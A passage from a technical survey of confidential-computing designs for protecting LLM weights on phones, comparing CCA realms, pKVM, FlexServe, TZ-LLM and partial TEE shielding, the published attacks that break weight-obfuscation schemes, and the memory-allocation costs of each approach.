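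*An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri et al., 2025) presents a way to deliver a secret model to a realm. An app starts the realm from a public image that a trusted third party has checked. The RMM then issues a signed report on the realm's initial contents and the phone's firmware. The model's owner checks the report before sending the model over an encrypted connection. The app sends inputs and receives outputs through a shared folder. The owner can also build limits into the image, such as an expiry date or a maximum number of uses.

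The tests covered eight models, from a 9 MB image classifier to TinyLlama-1.1B at 1,169 MB, all running without an accelerator. Running a model in a realm took 17% to 22% more instructions than running it in an ordinary virtual machine, mainly because exits from a realm take more steps. The tests counted instructions in Arm's simulator, which does not reproduce cache and memory timing, so these figures are not measured slowdowns. They also leave out the overhead of using a virtual machine at all.

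To measure the privacy benefit, Abdollahi and colleagues used *membership inference*, an attack that guesses whether a particular example was in the training data. The attacker could inspect the whole model when it was unprotected, but saw only its answers when it ran in the realm. Running the model in the realm lowered the attack's success rate by an average of 12.4 percentage points for AlexNet and 4.2 for ResNet18, or 8.3 overall.

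The benefit varied a lot. In three of the 18 tests, the attack did better against the realm, even though an attacker with the whole model could ignore the extra information and do at least as well. The attack was therefore somewhat erratic, and the average is only a rough guide. Both models were image classifiers, so the result is also weak evidence about LLMs. For a company worried about theft, the main benefit of a realm is that the attacker never gets the weights.

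*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2026) measured timings on a development board running a prototype of CCA. An assistant program and its LLM ran in separate realms and communicated through memory hidden from the normal world. The realms added at most 5.14% to the total response time compared with ordinary processes. The board is not real CCA hardware, so a phone with realms could behave differently. The board was also so slow that the chatbot took 290 seconds per query with Llama-3.2-1B, even with weights of about 4 bits. Almost all of that time was spent on inference on the processor. A practical assistant would need an extension that Arm plans, which will let realms use accelerators securely.

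Phones cannot use realms yet. *AgenTEE* reported in April 2026 that no native CCA hardware was commercially available, and that was probably still true of phone chips in late 2026. Developers who adopt pVMs now may be able to move to realms later, because Android defines a pVM as a virtual machine that can run in either the normal world or the realm world.

### FlexServe's objections

Wu and colleagues decided against pVMs for FlexServe partly because a guest needs its own kernel and supporting software in memory, while FlexServe reuses the phone's existing trusted operating system. ASGARD largely removes this objection for LLMs, since its 17.4 MB image is about 0.2% of the size of an 8 GB model. A running guest needs more memory than its image. In the 2025 realm study, the virtual machine running TinyLlama had 2,000 MB of memory for 1,169 MB of weights. But that included working memory for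 inference, which any design needs, and nobody had trimmed the guest as Moon and colleagues trimmed ASGARD's.

The other objection is that a hypervisor slows ordinary apps even when no model is running, while FlexServe can switch stage-2 translation off. The slowdown is small, and pKVM limits it by leaving the host's addresses unchanged in stage-2 translation, which lets it use large table entries. The slowdown should be smallest when the model isn't loaded and no donated pages break up those entries.

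If a phone already runs pKVM for other purposes, its apps incur this overhead whether or not the phone has a protected LLM. FlexServe would also be awkward to add to such a phone, because FlexServe's monitor and pKVM both need to control EL2 in the normal world. The phone maker would have to merge them, and could no longer turn translation off while another pVM was running.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of ASGARD's memory management is harder to answer. ASGARD lets the NPU access all of the guest's memory, so the host has to keep every page in place while the guest runs. This works for a 512 MB guest, but an 8 GB model would leave other apps as short of memory as a permanent TrustZone reservation would.

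pKVM does have a way to return part of a guest's memory. Through a mechanism called a *balloon*, the host asks for a certain amount and the guest chooses which pages to give up. An inference program could release its last layers first, just as FlexServe does. To add this to ASGARD, the hypervisor would have to remove each returned page from the NPU's SMMU tables before the host could use it. The guest would also have to respond quickly, before Android ran so short of memory that it killed `crosvm`.

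## Fourth position: shield only part of the model

The designs so far hide every weight from the kernel, which requires new ways to give the protected side gigabytes of memory and use of the NPU. *Partition* avoids both requirements by splitting the model between a TEE and the normal world. A TEE of ordinary size holds a small secret and does the light computation, while the phone's usual accelerator does the heavy arithmetic on disguised weights. However, researchers have broken most of the disguises with low enough overhead to use, including two published in 2025 as fixes for earlier ones.

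### The case for a small secret

In a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, the weights are used mainly in matrix multiplications. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that multiplications with weights take about 66% of the computation. Multiplications inside self-attention, which involve no weights, take another 25%, and everything else takes less than 8%. If an accelerator can do the multiplications on disguised numbers, the TEE only has to compute the rest and undo the disguise.

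Disguised weights can sit in ordinary memory. The kernel can load, drop and reload them like any app's data, because an attacker who reads them should learn nothing useful. Nobody has to clear contiguous memory, reprogram the TZASC or keep stage-2 translation on, and the accelerator keeps its normal driver. The only new secure-world code is one modest TA. If the disguise worked, this would probably be the easiest of the four positions to deploy on existing phones.

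### From hidden layers to disguised ones

DarkneTZ put the last layers of an image network in TrustZone, on the theory that they hold most of what the network learned about its particular task, and left the other layers readable. *TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on ResNet18, an image classifier. The four hidden layers contained more than 85% of the weights, but an attacker could still build a good copy of the model from the rest.

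Slalom, an earlier design, sent all the weight multiplications to a graphics processor (GPU) and kept the other steps in Intel SGX, a TEE built into many Intel processors. It hid the network's inputs from the GPU with random noise but left the weights readable. SOTER, ShadowNet and TransLinkGuard later disguised the weights too, mostly by shuffling the columns of each matrix, multiplying them by secret numbers, or both.

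### A masked multiplication

Suppose a weight matrix has two columns, (2, 1) and (1, 3), and the input is (3, 4). The processor multiplies the input by each column entry by entry and adds the products, which gives 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10 for the first column and 3 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 15 for the second.

Before shipping the model, its owner multiplies the first column by 5 and the second by 2, then swaps them. The accelerator's memory now holds (2, 6) and (10, 5). The TEE holds the secret, which is the two multipliers and the swap. One multiplication then goes like this:

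1. The TEE adds random noise, say (1, 2), to the input and sends out (4, 6).
2. The accelerator multiplies this by the disguised columns and returns 44 and 70.
3. The TEE subtracts the noise's effect on each result, which is 14 and 20, leaving 30 and 50.
4. The TEE swaps these and divides by 5 and 2, which gives 10 and 15.

The accelerator has received neither the true weights nor the true input. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it does about 16.8 million multiplications per token, while the TEE does only 4,096 divisions to undo the scaling.

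Step 3 is harder because the TEE has to multiply the fresh noise by the whole matrix to find the noise's effect. This is as much work as the multiplication the TEE was meant to avoid.

### How often the processor changes worlds

Each offload requires a trip out of the TEE and back, which takes two world switches. In a typical transformer layer, the TEE can send one input for the query, key and value calculations together. The attention output takes another trip and the feed-forward part takes two, for a total of four trips, or eight switches. If the accelerator also does the two multiplications inside self-attention, the total rises to six trips, or 12 switches.

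For a model with 32 layers, this comes to between 256 and 384 switches. Prefill makes these switches once for the whole prompt, while decode repeats them for every token. Some designs switch less often. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes TransLinkGuard as entering the TEE twice per layer, which makes four switches per layer and 128 per token.

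The switches may take little time. Sun, Jiang and colleagues found that switching took a trivial share of the time for image models on a phone-class board. Moving the data and correcting the results took longer. When Wang, Dong and colleagues timed their own scheme on a desktop PC, the GPU's arithmetic took 16% of the time, data transfer 20%, undoing the disguise 41%, and the TEE's other calculations 23%.

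These proportions matter most for decode, which the NPU speeds up only a little. A partitioned model could easily lose that gain to the trips and corrections.

### Shuffling and scaling leave directions unchanged

A column of weights can be drawn as an arrow, with a length and a direction. In the example above, the column (2, 1) became (10, 5), which is five times longer but points the same way. Moving the column elsewhere in the matrix doesn't change its direction either.

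This matters because the attacker usually has a public model to compare the arrows with. Companies usually make a private model by fine-tuning a public one, and fine-tuning barely turns the arrows. Wang, Dong and colleagues measured the difference in direction on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated. A fine-tuned column was 0.0006 from its public original on average and about 0.80 from the next closest public column. An attacker can therefore match disguised columns to their public originals and undo the shuffle. A little training then restores the lengths.

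They tested this attack on five disguises: SOTER, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, Tempo and ShadowNet. The models were BERT-Base, GPT2-Base, ViT-Base (an image model) and GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. The attacker could query the protected model for labeled examples amounting to less than 1% of its training data. They compared this attacker with a *black-box* attacker, who sees only a model's answers and has to train a copy from them.

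On average, the stolen copies were 1.67 times as accurate as the black-box copies. The ratio was 1.70 with no protection, so the disguises made almost no difference. When GPT2-XL was used to classify sentences as positive or negative, the stolen copies scored 94.7% to 95.2%, compared with 67% for the black-box copy.

Earlier tests had missed the problem because they used a weaker attack, training a copy directly from the disguised weights. Wang, Dong and colleagues repeated that attack and got results close to random guessing.

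The attack requires a public model from which the secret one was derived. If a company trains its model from scratch, the attacker has nothing to match against, and Wang, Dong and colleagues accept that simple disguises may still work in that case. But most secret weights on phones are probably private fine-tunes of public models, and the attack works best on those.

### Reused noise is not random enough

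The noise in the worked example protects the input, and in TransLinkGuard it also protects the secret shuffle. Saini and colleagues showed why producing this noise properly is hard in a small TEE. One feed-forward matrix in Llama-3-8B needs 224 MB in the number format the calculation requires, far more than TrustZone's usual secure memory. Even on a server with enough memory, computing the effect of fresh noise took more than 70 milliseconds per layer, or over two seconds per token.

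To save time, a system can prepare a few noise vectors in advance, store their effects, and mix them in random proportions each time. With ten vectors, this takes 0.7 MB and 0.23 milliseconds per layer. In Saini and colleagues' test with a 128-token prompt, the time to first token was 3.61 seconds with prepared noise and 187 seconds with fresh noise. Their program was single-threaded, so using several cores would narrow the gap, but probably not enough to make fresh noise practical.

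The shortcut fails because every mixture stays within the few directions that the prepared vectors span. Suppose the TEE in the small example had only one prepared vector, (1, 2), and multiplied it by a new random number each time. Doubling the first number of the masked input and subtracting the second would always cancel the noise, so the mask would never hide that combination of the input's numbers. For example, the true input (3, 4) and the masked input (4, 6) both give 2.

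In Llama-3-8B, each masked vector has 14,336 numbers, so ten prepared vectors can disturb only ten of 14,336 independent directions. An attacker who has seen slightly more than ten samples of the noise can read the rest. Preparing more vectors doesn't help much, because attack time grows only in proportion to their number, and a TEE with 128 MB holds at most about 56 per layer.

Saini and colleagues simulated a TransLinkGuard-like system with prepared noise and recovered the secrets of one Llama-3-8B layer in about 6.2 minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. A layer of the 405-billion-weight Llama-3.1 took 101 minutes. The reconstructed 8B model scored 82.34% on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the TEE.

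This attack works even if the model wasn't derived from a public one, so training from scratch does not prevent it. It assumes the attacker can send chosen values to the TEE's masking function, which seems reasonable because an attacker who controls the kernel controls everything that reaches the TEE from outside.

The same weakness affects how SOTER and TSQP check the accelerator's results. They hide test inputs with known answers among the real inputs, but they create those tests by mixing inputs from a small fixed set. Saini and colleagues could identify the tests, return the correct answers for them and tamper with everything else. A compromised kernel could use this attack to alter an assistant's answers.

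### Two repairs that shared a flaw

Wang, Dong and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak to defend against their own attack. It adds different multiples of one secret vector to the columns before shuffling them, which changes each column's direction. The TEE can remove the addition with little computation because it involves only one vector. Against ArrowCloak, their attack did only 1.10 times as well as a black-box attacker.

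Xiong, Sun and colleagues, in *LoRO* (2025), added a mask that changes every weight in the matrix. The mask is the product of two thin matrices, which makes it *low-rank*: although it has as many entries as the weights, a few vectors determine them all. If *W* is the weight matrix, the accelerator holds

*W* + *AB*ᵀ

where *A* and *B* each have only a few columns. For an input *x*, the TEE calculates *xA*, multiplies the short result by *B*ᵀ and subtracts it from the accelerator's answer. With 4,096 rows and two columns in each thin matrix, this takes about 16,000 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. LoRO also builds the masks for all the layers from a few shared pieces, which reduces the secure memory from gigabytes to tens of megabytes. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, thieves did 0.94 times as well as a black-box attacker, compared with at least 3.37 times for earlier disguises.

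Neither repair lasted. In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that seven published schemes use combinations of just four operations: shuffling columns, scaling them, changing a few scattered entries and adding a low-rank mask. They proved that any affordable combination of these has the form

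(*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π

where *S* changes the scattered entries, *L* is the low-rank mask, *D* scales the columns and Π shuffles them. Then they attacked this general form, which covers ArrowCloak, LoRO and TSQP.

The weakness is similar to that of prepared noise. A low-rank mask can change the columns in only a few directions, so their components at right angles to those directions stay the same. ArrowCloak and LoRO also change their masks regularly to stop an attacker from collecting evidence about any one mask. But the underlying weights stay the same, so each new mask gives the attacker another view of those weights.

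Zhou and colleagues extracted close copies of BERT-Base, ViT-Base and two small versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, despite the earlier defenses. Like the attack on directions, their attack relies on a small amount of task data and the public model from which the protected one was derived.

They also proposed two operations that mix columns and disturb the rows. With these added, their attack did no better on average than a black-box one. But they tried only their existing attack, without adapting it to the new defense, and they don't claim that the defense is secure in general. LoRO and ArrowCloak had also passed the tests available when they were published.

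All these schemes have the same problem. A completely random mask would hide the weights, but removing its effect would take the TEE as much computation as the original multiplication. A mask that takes less computation to remove needs some regular structure, and so far attackers have used that structure to defeat the mask.

### Masks that cancel in the next layer

The TEE could use stronger masks if it didn't have to remove them after every multiplication. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, arrange for each layer to cancel the mask left by the one before. They replace the weight matrix *W* of layer *i* with

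*Q*ᵢ₋₁⁻¹ *W* *Q*ᵢ

where the *Q*s are random matrices that only the TEE knows. The input to the layer arrives already multiplied by *Q*ᵢ₋₁, which the first factor cancels. The output leaves multiplied by *Q*ᵢ, ready for the next layer. The TEE masks the input at the start and unmasks the result at the end, so it takes part only twice per inference, however many layers the model has.

Steps other than matrix multiplication are harder, because a function applied to masked numbers gives the wrong answer. For these steps, Amulet temporarily replaces the mask with a shuffle and hides the real values inside a larger matrix. Mao and colleagues found that the extra matrices increased the size of ResNet-152, an image classifier, from 223 to 677 MB.

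Mao and colleagues argue that the disguised weights of each layer carry no information at all about the originals, even for an attacker with unlimited computing power. This is a much stronger claim than surviving a particular attack, but it covers layers one at a time. In the attention block, the disguised value and output matrices multiply to

*N*⁻¹ (*W*ᵥ*W*ₒ) *N*

where *N* is the block's secret mask. A matrix keeps its eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterize it, when it is surrounded in this way. An attacker could therefore calculate the eigenvalues of *W*ᵥ*W*ₒ exactly. That is a long way from having the weights, though it might be enough to identify the public model they came from. The information that leaks from the whole model is therefore not zero.

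Amulet's tests also leave some doubt about whether it is practical for generating text. The largest model tested was GPT-2-xl, and the language task was to classify sentences. Each inference needs fresh masks, which took 0.72 seconds to prepare for the smallest GPT-2. A phone could prepare some masks while idle, but if each output token counts as an inference, a 100-token answer would need 72 seconds of preparation for that model.

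*SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) also passes masked values through consecutive layers to reduce the number of trips to the TEE. It repeatedly mixes groups of columns together and shuffles them, so that no column keeps its original direction. The paper reports speeds up to 13.80 times those of earlier disguises. Neither SLIM nor Amulet is among the seven schemes that Zhou and colleagues analyzed, so that attack doesn't show whether they are secure.

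### Hiding only the weights that matter

Like DarkneTZ, TensorShield protects only part of the network, but it selects that part by measuring each block of weights. Sun, Jiang and colleagues score a block by how much it contributes to the model's task and how much its behavior differs from that of the public model it was derived from, so a block the attacker could download anyway scores low. They then simulate a theft and add blocks to the protected set until the thief does at most about one percentage point better than against a fully hidden model.

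For ResNet18 on one set of images, hiding about 8% of the weights was enough to protect the model. Across all the tests, attackers were 1.03 times as successful at stealing a partly hidden model as at stealing a fully hidden one.

Simulating an attack is a sensible way to choose which parts to shield, but it guarantees little against a thief with a better method. TensorShield also disguises some of its critical blocks and sends them to the GPU, so its security partly depends on thieves being unable to undo the disguise. The tests covered only image classifiers, and the team left LLMs for later. If an LLM with eight billion weights also needed 8% of them hidden, the hidden weights would take up 640 MB at 8 bits per weight, ten times the secure memory on the team's larger board.

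For a private fine-tune, the secret part may already be separate. Developers often fine-tune a model by training small add-on matrices, called *LoRA adapters*, and leaving the public weights unchanged. The TEE could hold just the adapters. However, adapters usually sit throughout the network, so the TEE has to take part in layer after layer. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the resulting communication was too slow.

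### Speed on desktops and on phone-class boards

| System | Reported speed | Test hardware |
|---|---|---|
| ArrowCloak | 1.46 times Slalom's delay; 2.83 times faster than running everything in the TEE | Desktop PC with Intel SGX and a GeForce GTX 1080 |
| LoRO | 1.49 times the delay of unprotected inference | Intel SGX and Arm TrustZone |
| Amulet | 2.8 to 4.8 times the delay of unprotected inference | Laptop with Intel SGX and a GeForce RTX 2070 |
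| TensorShield | On average, 4.32 times faster than running everything in the TEE on the HiKey960, and 2.11 times faster on the Raspberry Pi | HiKey960, a phone-class board, and Raspberry Pi 3B+, both with TrustZone |

Saini and colleagues' timings come from a server with Intel SGX and an A100, a data-center GPU. A fast separate GPU favors partitioning, because offloading saves more time when the GPU is much faster than the TEE's processor.

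Sun, Jiang and colleagues found that on phone hardware, partial shielding can be slower than running the whole model in TrustZone. They tested ResNet18 on the HiKey960 both ways, using GroupCover, a heavier disguise that mixes columns, for the partial shielding. For small images, TrustZone alone took 0.30 seconds and GroupCover took 0.93. For larger images, GroupCover was somewhat faster, at 1.08 seconds against 1.37, but it ran out of secure memory on the largest. TensorShield did better partly because it checks whether each block would run faster on the processor or the GPU.

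The comparisons with running everything in the TEE also assume a TEE without an accelerator. Xiong and colleagues report a delay 112 times normal for that design, with secure memory capped at 128 MB. TZ-LLM keeps the whole model in the secure world but can use the NPU, so it adds far less delay. If a phone can run TZ-LLM, there is little reason to rely on a disguise of uncertain strength.

### What the normal world still sees

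Hiding the weights, even perfectly, may leave the user's data exposed. Most of these designs are meant to stop the phone's owner from stealing the model, so they have no reason to hide the owner's inputs. Sun, Jiang and colleagues call protecting users' inputs unnecessary, and Mao and colleagues say that they don't address it. Amulet's input starts in normal memory and its answer returns there, so a compromised kernel can read both.

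Some designs also expose data during the calculation. SOTER sends unmasked activations to the accelerator. In TransLinkGuard, the shuffles on the input and the weights cancel during attention, so the accelerator produces the true queries, keys and values. The keys and values make up the KV cache, so an attacker could test guesses about the conversation against them, using the public ancestor to approximate the weights.

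Designs that add noise to every offloaded input hide more, provided the noise is never reused. The accelerator still has access to the size of each matrix, which reveals the model's architecture and the number of tokens in the prompt.

*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) is meant to protect users' data on shared cloud GPUs. It mixes the activations for each batch of tokens with a new random matrix before sending them to an untrusted accelerator, so that the accelerator cannot read them or combine information across batches. A phone that had to keep both a private model and a private conversation from its kernel would also need to disguise the model's weights.

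## What flexible secure memory costs, and who pays

Most low-overhead ways to obfuscate weights have failed, so a phone that must keep a model secret has to put all of it in secure memory, which other apps would otherwise use. TZ-LLM and FlexServe both borrow that memory from the kernel. TZ-LLM needs contiguous memory, so the kernel has to do a few seconds of heavy copying to move other apps' data out of the way. FlexServe can quickly take free pages from anywhere, but it protects them with stage-2 translation, which slows every app slightly while the translation is on.

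The two teams' measurements of these overheads agree fairly well. Which overhead is easier to tolerate depends mainly on how fast the kernel can clear memory and whether the phone keeps part of the model loaded between questions.

### Claiming and returning 8 GB

On a 16 GB board with half its memory in use, Wu and colleagues needed 6.44 seconds to claim 8 GB as one contiguous block and 0.57 seconds to claim it page by page. TZ-LLM, by Wang and colleagues, reports up to 4.2 seconds for a contiguous block of the same size, or about 2.1 seconds at its best speed with four threads.

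One contiguous allocation took three times as long as the other on the same Rockchip chip, probably because of differences in the number of threads, the kernel version (Linux 5.10 for TZ-LLM, 6.1 for FlexServe) and how much of the block was occupied. Contiguous allocation therefore doesn't inherently take 6.44 seconds. The faster method used four threads but was only twice as fast as with one, so it used about twice as much processor time, roughly 8.4 core-seconds instead of 4.2. The same cores also have to decrypt weights and do part of the computation.

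Returning 8 GB took 0.73 seconds with contiguous memory and 0.08 seconds with FlexServe, which delays wiping the pages. Much of the delayed wiping adds no work, because the kernel often overwrites a page anyway before giving it to an app. The memory is returned after the answer, so the user doesn't wait for it, but an app that urgently needs memory does.

Using the NPU adds a delay that doesn't depend on the allocator. Mapping 8 GB in the NPU's SMMU tables took about 0.43 seconds with or without FlexServe's protection.

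### When the kernel cannot clear the block

Contiguous allocation can also fail. *CMA allocations fail due to pinned MOVABLE pages* (Yescas and Singh, 2025), a talk to Linux developers by two Google engineers, describes a camera app that asked for 254 MB of contiguous memory and didn't get it. A system update had filled the reserved region with pages that it was reading from or writing to storage, and the kernel can't move a page during such a transfer. Each transfer is short, but new ones keep starting, so every attempt to clear the block finds another page that can't be moved. The blockage can last for seconds. Google made the kernel retry up to five times, but allocations still fail on users' phones.

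An 8 GB model needs about 32 times as much memory as that camera app and a much larger reserved region than phones have now, which Yescas and Singh put at usually 2 GB or more, or 20% of memory. Fixed pages are a particular problem for TZ-LLM because each new block must adjoin the previous one, so the kernel can't skip a page and continue beyond it. FlexServe can use a different page instead. Both teams created memory pressure with a stress-testing program, which doesn't reproduce the storage traffic of a system update.

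Linux developers have a possible remedy called *guaranteed CMA*. *The guaranteed contiguous memory allocator* (Corbet, 2025) explains that the kernel reserves a block of memory at boot and fills it only with copies of file data that it can drop at any moment. When something needs the block, the kernel discards the copies instead of moving them, so allocation is quick and always succeeds if the request fits. Many Android vendors already use a version of this, according to *Guaranteed CMA* (Baghdasaryan, 2025), a set of proposed changes to the Linux kernel.

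Apps can't keep their own working data in the reserved block, so on a 16 GB phone, an 8 GB reservation would leave only half the memory for everything except cached files. This is still much better than locking up 8 GB permanently, because cached files make apps open faster between answers. But the phone could discard several gigabytes of them for each answer, and apps would then have to read their files again, perhaps while the model was loading from the same storage device.

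A smaller reservation would be easier to accept. Guaranteed and ordinary CMA can run side by side, so a phone could reserve 1 or 2 GB for the model's first layers and use ordinary CMA for the rest. Neither TZ-LLM nor FlexServe has tried guaranteed CMA, which could remove much of FlexServe's advantage in allocation speed.

### What other apps lose

Wang and colleagues found that stage-2 translation, with 4 KB table entries throughout, slowed Geekbench, a set of tests based on everyday computing tasks, by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst. Wu and colleagues found an average slowdown of 2.46% on SPEC CPU, a more demanding set of processor tests. On phones that run pKVM, apps already experience part of this slowdown because pKVM keeps stage-2 translation on for the main operating system, as described in Android's documentation.

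Contiguous allocation slowed Geekbench by up to 6.7% compared with an unprotected model already in memory, and by up to 5.8% compared with one loading from flash. Wang and colleagues produced this worst case by repeatedly starting the model and releasing all its memory. In normal use, the slowdown ends when prefill does. The corresponding maximum for translation is 9.8%, and the average is 2.0%.

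On TZ-LLM's board, prefill of a 512-token prompt takes about 13 seconds. At the worst-case slowdown for contiguous allocation, 6.7%, an app loses about 0.9 seconds of work during that time. At the average slowdown for translation, 2.0%, an app loses 72 seconds over an hour. By this rough calculation, apps lose more work in total to translation that stays on all day unless the user asks more than about 80 questions an hour, even though comparing a worst case with an average favors translation. If FlexServe turns translation off after each answer, an app loses 0.6 seconds over a 30-second answer, slightly less than with contiguous allocation.

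Geekbench measures total work, so its 6.7% doesn't show that an app that reads a lot of memory could stutter badly for a few seconds. Wu and colleagues ran SQLite, a small database program that many phone apps use, on separate cores while each system allocated 8 GB. SQLite held 3 GB of data in memory and kept reading 1 GB of it. Its latency rose to as much as 3.27 times normal with contiguous allocation and 1.31 times with FlexServe. Copying gigabytes of pages uses up memory bandwidth, and the processor has to look up a new address translation for every page moved.

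Both overheads are small compared with how much an LLM slows a phone without any protection. Xin, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference in the Shadows*, ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B on a OnePlus 13 while someone swiped through each of 25 popular apps. The share of frames that visibly stuttered rose by 153%. Scores on processor and graphics benchmarks fell by 37% to 50%, while the model itself lost less than 2% of its speed. The processor and graphics unit slowed down because they were waiting for memory, not because they were overloaded. Phone chips give the NPU's memory traffic priority, a choice that dates from when NPUs mainly processed live video.

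This makes a 2% or 7% slowdown during an answer hard to notice. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a slowdown that continues after the answer, when the NPU is idle but stage-2 translation may still be on. The average delay for data missing from the processor's caches also rose 3.5 times while the LLM ran, so the extra table lookups that stage-2 translation requires could take longer during that time.

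Xin and colleagues also built a system that makes the model yield memory bandwidth to apps that need it, which reduced stuttering by 58.5% on average. A phone maker that wants apps to run smoothly would probably gain more from such a system than from the choice of allocator.

### A worked example

Wu and colleagues' stage times show when allocation delays the first token. Loading 8 GB of weights takes 3.27 seconds, and decrypting them takes 1.32. Computing a 128-token prompt on the NPU takes 1.94 seconds, measured without protection. Allocating memory takes 0.57 seconds by page or 6.44 seconds contiguously. If the stages ran one after another, they would take 7.1 seconds with page allocation and 13.0 with contiguous allocation.

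Both systems overlap these stages, but the total can't be shorter than the slowest one. If the phone already holds a fraction *f* of the weights, the first three stages shrink but computation doesn't:

TTFT ≥ max((1 − *f*) × *allocation*, (1 − *f*) × *loading*, (1 − *f*) × *decryption*, *computation*)

The table gives this lower bound and the stage that determines it. Its last column uses Wang and colleagues' four-thread speed, at which allocation takes 2.1 seconds.

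| Case | By page | Contiguous, 6.44 s | Contiguous, 2.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing cached | 3.27 s, loading | 6.44 s, allocation | 3.27 s, loading |
| Half the weights cached | 1.94 s, computation | 3.22 s, allocation | 1.94 s, computation |
| Nothing cached, NPU four times faster | 3.27 s, loading | 6.44 s, allocation | 3.27 s, loading |
| Half cached, NPU four times faster | 1.63 s, loading | 3.22 s, allocation | 1.63 s, loading |

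With the slow contiguous allocator, the lower bound for a cold start is almost twice as long as with page allocation. This fits the average speedup of 1.87 times Wu and colleagues measured with 128-token prompts. With the fast allocator, the lower bound is the same as with page allocation, because the kernel can clear memory faster than the phone can read the weights from storage. Much of the dispute about waiting times therefore depends on which of these two steps is faster.

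Caching weights between questions reduces the difference but leaves less memory for other apps. Computation becomes the limit on startup speed only when the phone keeps at least 41% of the weights (3.2 GB) in memory with page allocation, or about 1.7 times as much (70%, or 5.6 GB) with the slow contiguous allocator.

Making the NPU four times faster doesn't improve a cold start, because computation wasn't the slowest stage. To benefit fully, the phone would have to cache more of the weights, about 85% with page allocation and 92% with slow contiguous allocation. When half the weights are cached, the faster NPU widens the gap between page allocation and slow contiguous allocation from 66% to 97%. This supports Wu and colleagues' expectation that FlexServe's lead over a contiguous design would grow with a better NPU. A real NPU upgrade would help somewhat less, because part of the computation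 runs on the CPU cores.

Actual waits will be longer than these figures. The first layer has nothing to overlap with unless it is cached, and setting up the NPU's tables takes time. The stages also compete for the same cores and memory bandwidth. Contiguous allocation adds much more work for the cores, so TZ-LLM could still be slower where the table shows a tie.

### The same model on a real phone

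These stage times come from a development board. *EdgeFlow* (Yan, Shen et al., 2026) measured cold starts without protection on a Xiaomi 15 Pro, a high-end phone with 16 GB of memory. The tests ran Llama3 8B with a 128-token prompt on llm.npu, an existing program that runs LLMs on phone NPUs. The first token took 51.2 seconds, mostly because llm.npu prepared the model for the NPU each time. Storing the prepared model reduced this to 10.5 seconds, and overlapping loading with computation reduced it to 9.1. The computation spent 7.4 of those seconds waiting for weights.

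In a separate test, the team read the 8-bit weights from the phone's storage in 3.03 seconds, close to the 3.27 seconds on Wu and colleagues' board, so the storage wasn't unusually slow. The rest of the wait probably comes from how llm.npu loads its prepared model. The lower bounds for loading therefore look realistic for a good phone, but software can easily add several seconds.

Yan and colleagues cite research that found users lose patience after about seven seconds. To start faster than that, llm.npu had to keep 4 GB of the model in memory, a quarter of the phone's total. The slow contiguous allocator takes at least 6.44 seconds even without the extra delays, which is close to the seven-second limit. Page allocation stays a few seconds under it.

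Their own system, EdgeFlow, avoids the reservation by storing less important weights with fewer bits, which leaves less to read. It produced the first token 1.55 times faster than llm.npu. A protected model could use the same method, which would also shorten decryption. But the NPU accepts only certain number formats, so the cores have to expand the weights to 8 bits before use. If the phone keeps the expanded weights, it still has to claim 8 GB. In one of the team's tests, a compact format reduced reading time to 1.60 seconds. Even the four-thread allocator, at 2.1 seconds, would then be slower than storage, and page allocation would regain a small advantage.

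### Memory between answers

Keeping the whole model loaded while nobody is using it takes memory from apps that may need it, but unloading it completely means loading it again for every question. FlexServe lets the kernel request part of the model's memory back, so the amount kept loaded isn't fixed.

This cooperation works by shrinking the model's share of memory when apps need more. If apps need all of that share, the next question requires a cold start, whatever the policy, so the assistant isn't guaranteed to start quickly.

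TZ-LLM also releases its last layers when the normal world runs short of memory, so cooperation doesn't require scattered pages, but resizing takes longer with contiguous memory. On Wu and colleagues' board, claiming a gigabyte took 0.8 seconds contiguously and 0.07 seconds by page. If a game takes 4 GB from the model and the user then asks a question, allocating that memory again takes 3.2 seconds contiguously, or 1.1 at Wang and colleagues' best speed, compared with 0.3 by page. A contiguous design should therefore release memory less readily, even though this hurts other apps. FlexServe can release more because it can reclaim memory faster if it gives up too much.

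### Caching weights with translation off

FlexServe can't have both low overhead for apps and a quick start, because the first depends on turning stage-2 translation off when the model is idle and the second depends on cached weights. Decrypted weights in hidden pages become readable as soon as translation goes off, so Wang and colleagues point out that the system would first have to wipe them. FlexServe likewise turns translation off only after it has released all hidden pages and the NPU. Wu and colleagues' statement that turning translation off removes the overhead entirely is therefore correct only for a phone that starts every answer without cached weights.

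Restarting translation takes only 0.13 milliseconds, plus 2.83 milliseconds to check that nobody has tampered with the monitor. The obstacle is finding somewhere to keep the weights in the meantime. Two arrangements might solve this, but neither team has tested them.

One option is to cache the weights in encrypted form. The kernel could keep them in ordinary memory like any other file and drop them when it needed the space, and translation could stay off. When a question arrived, the TA would check the weights for tampering and decrypt them. Decrypting all 8 GB takes 1.32 seconds, less than the 1.94 seconds of computation, so the lower bound in the worked example would be the same as with decrypted weights in memory. With an NPU four times faster, computation would take only about 0.5 seconds, and decryption would raise the lower bound to 1.32 seconds. The TA decrypts weights in place, so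 after each answer the phone would have to encrypt them again or reread them from storage.

The other is to keep only the first layers in a contiguous block behind the TZASC, which protects them whether or not translation is on. The remaining layers would use hidden pages during an answer and release them afterwards. In the worked example, the block would need to be about 3.2 GB, a fifth of a 16 GB phone's memory, for computation to become the limit. The slow allocator would take about 2.6 seconds to clear that much, but only once if the phone kept the block. FlexServe already stores its program code behind the TZASC, so the combination seems feasible. A faster NPU would make it less attractive, because the block would have to grow to almost 7 GB.

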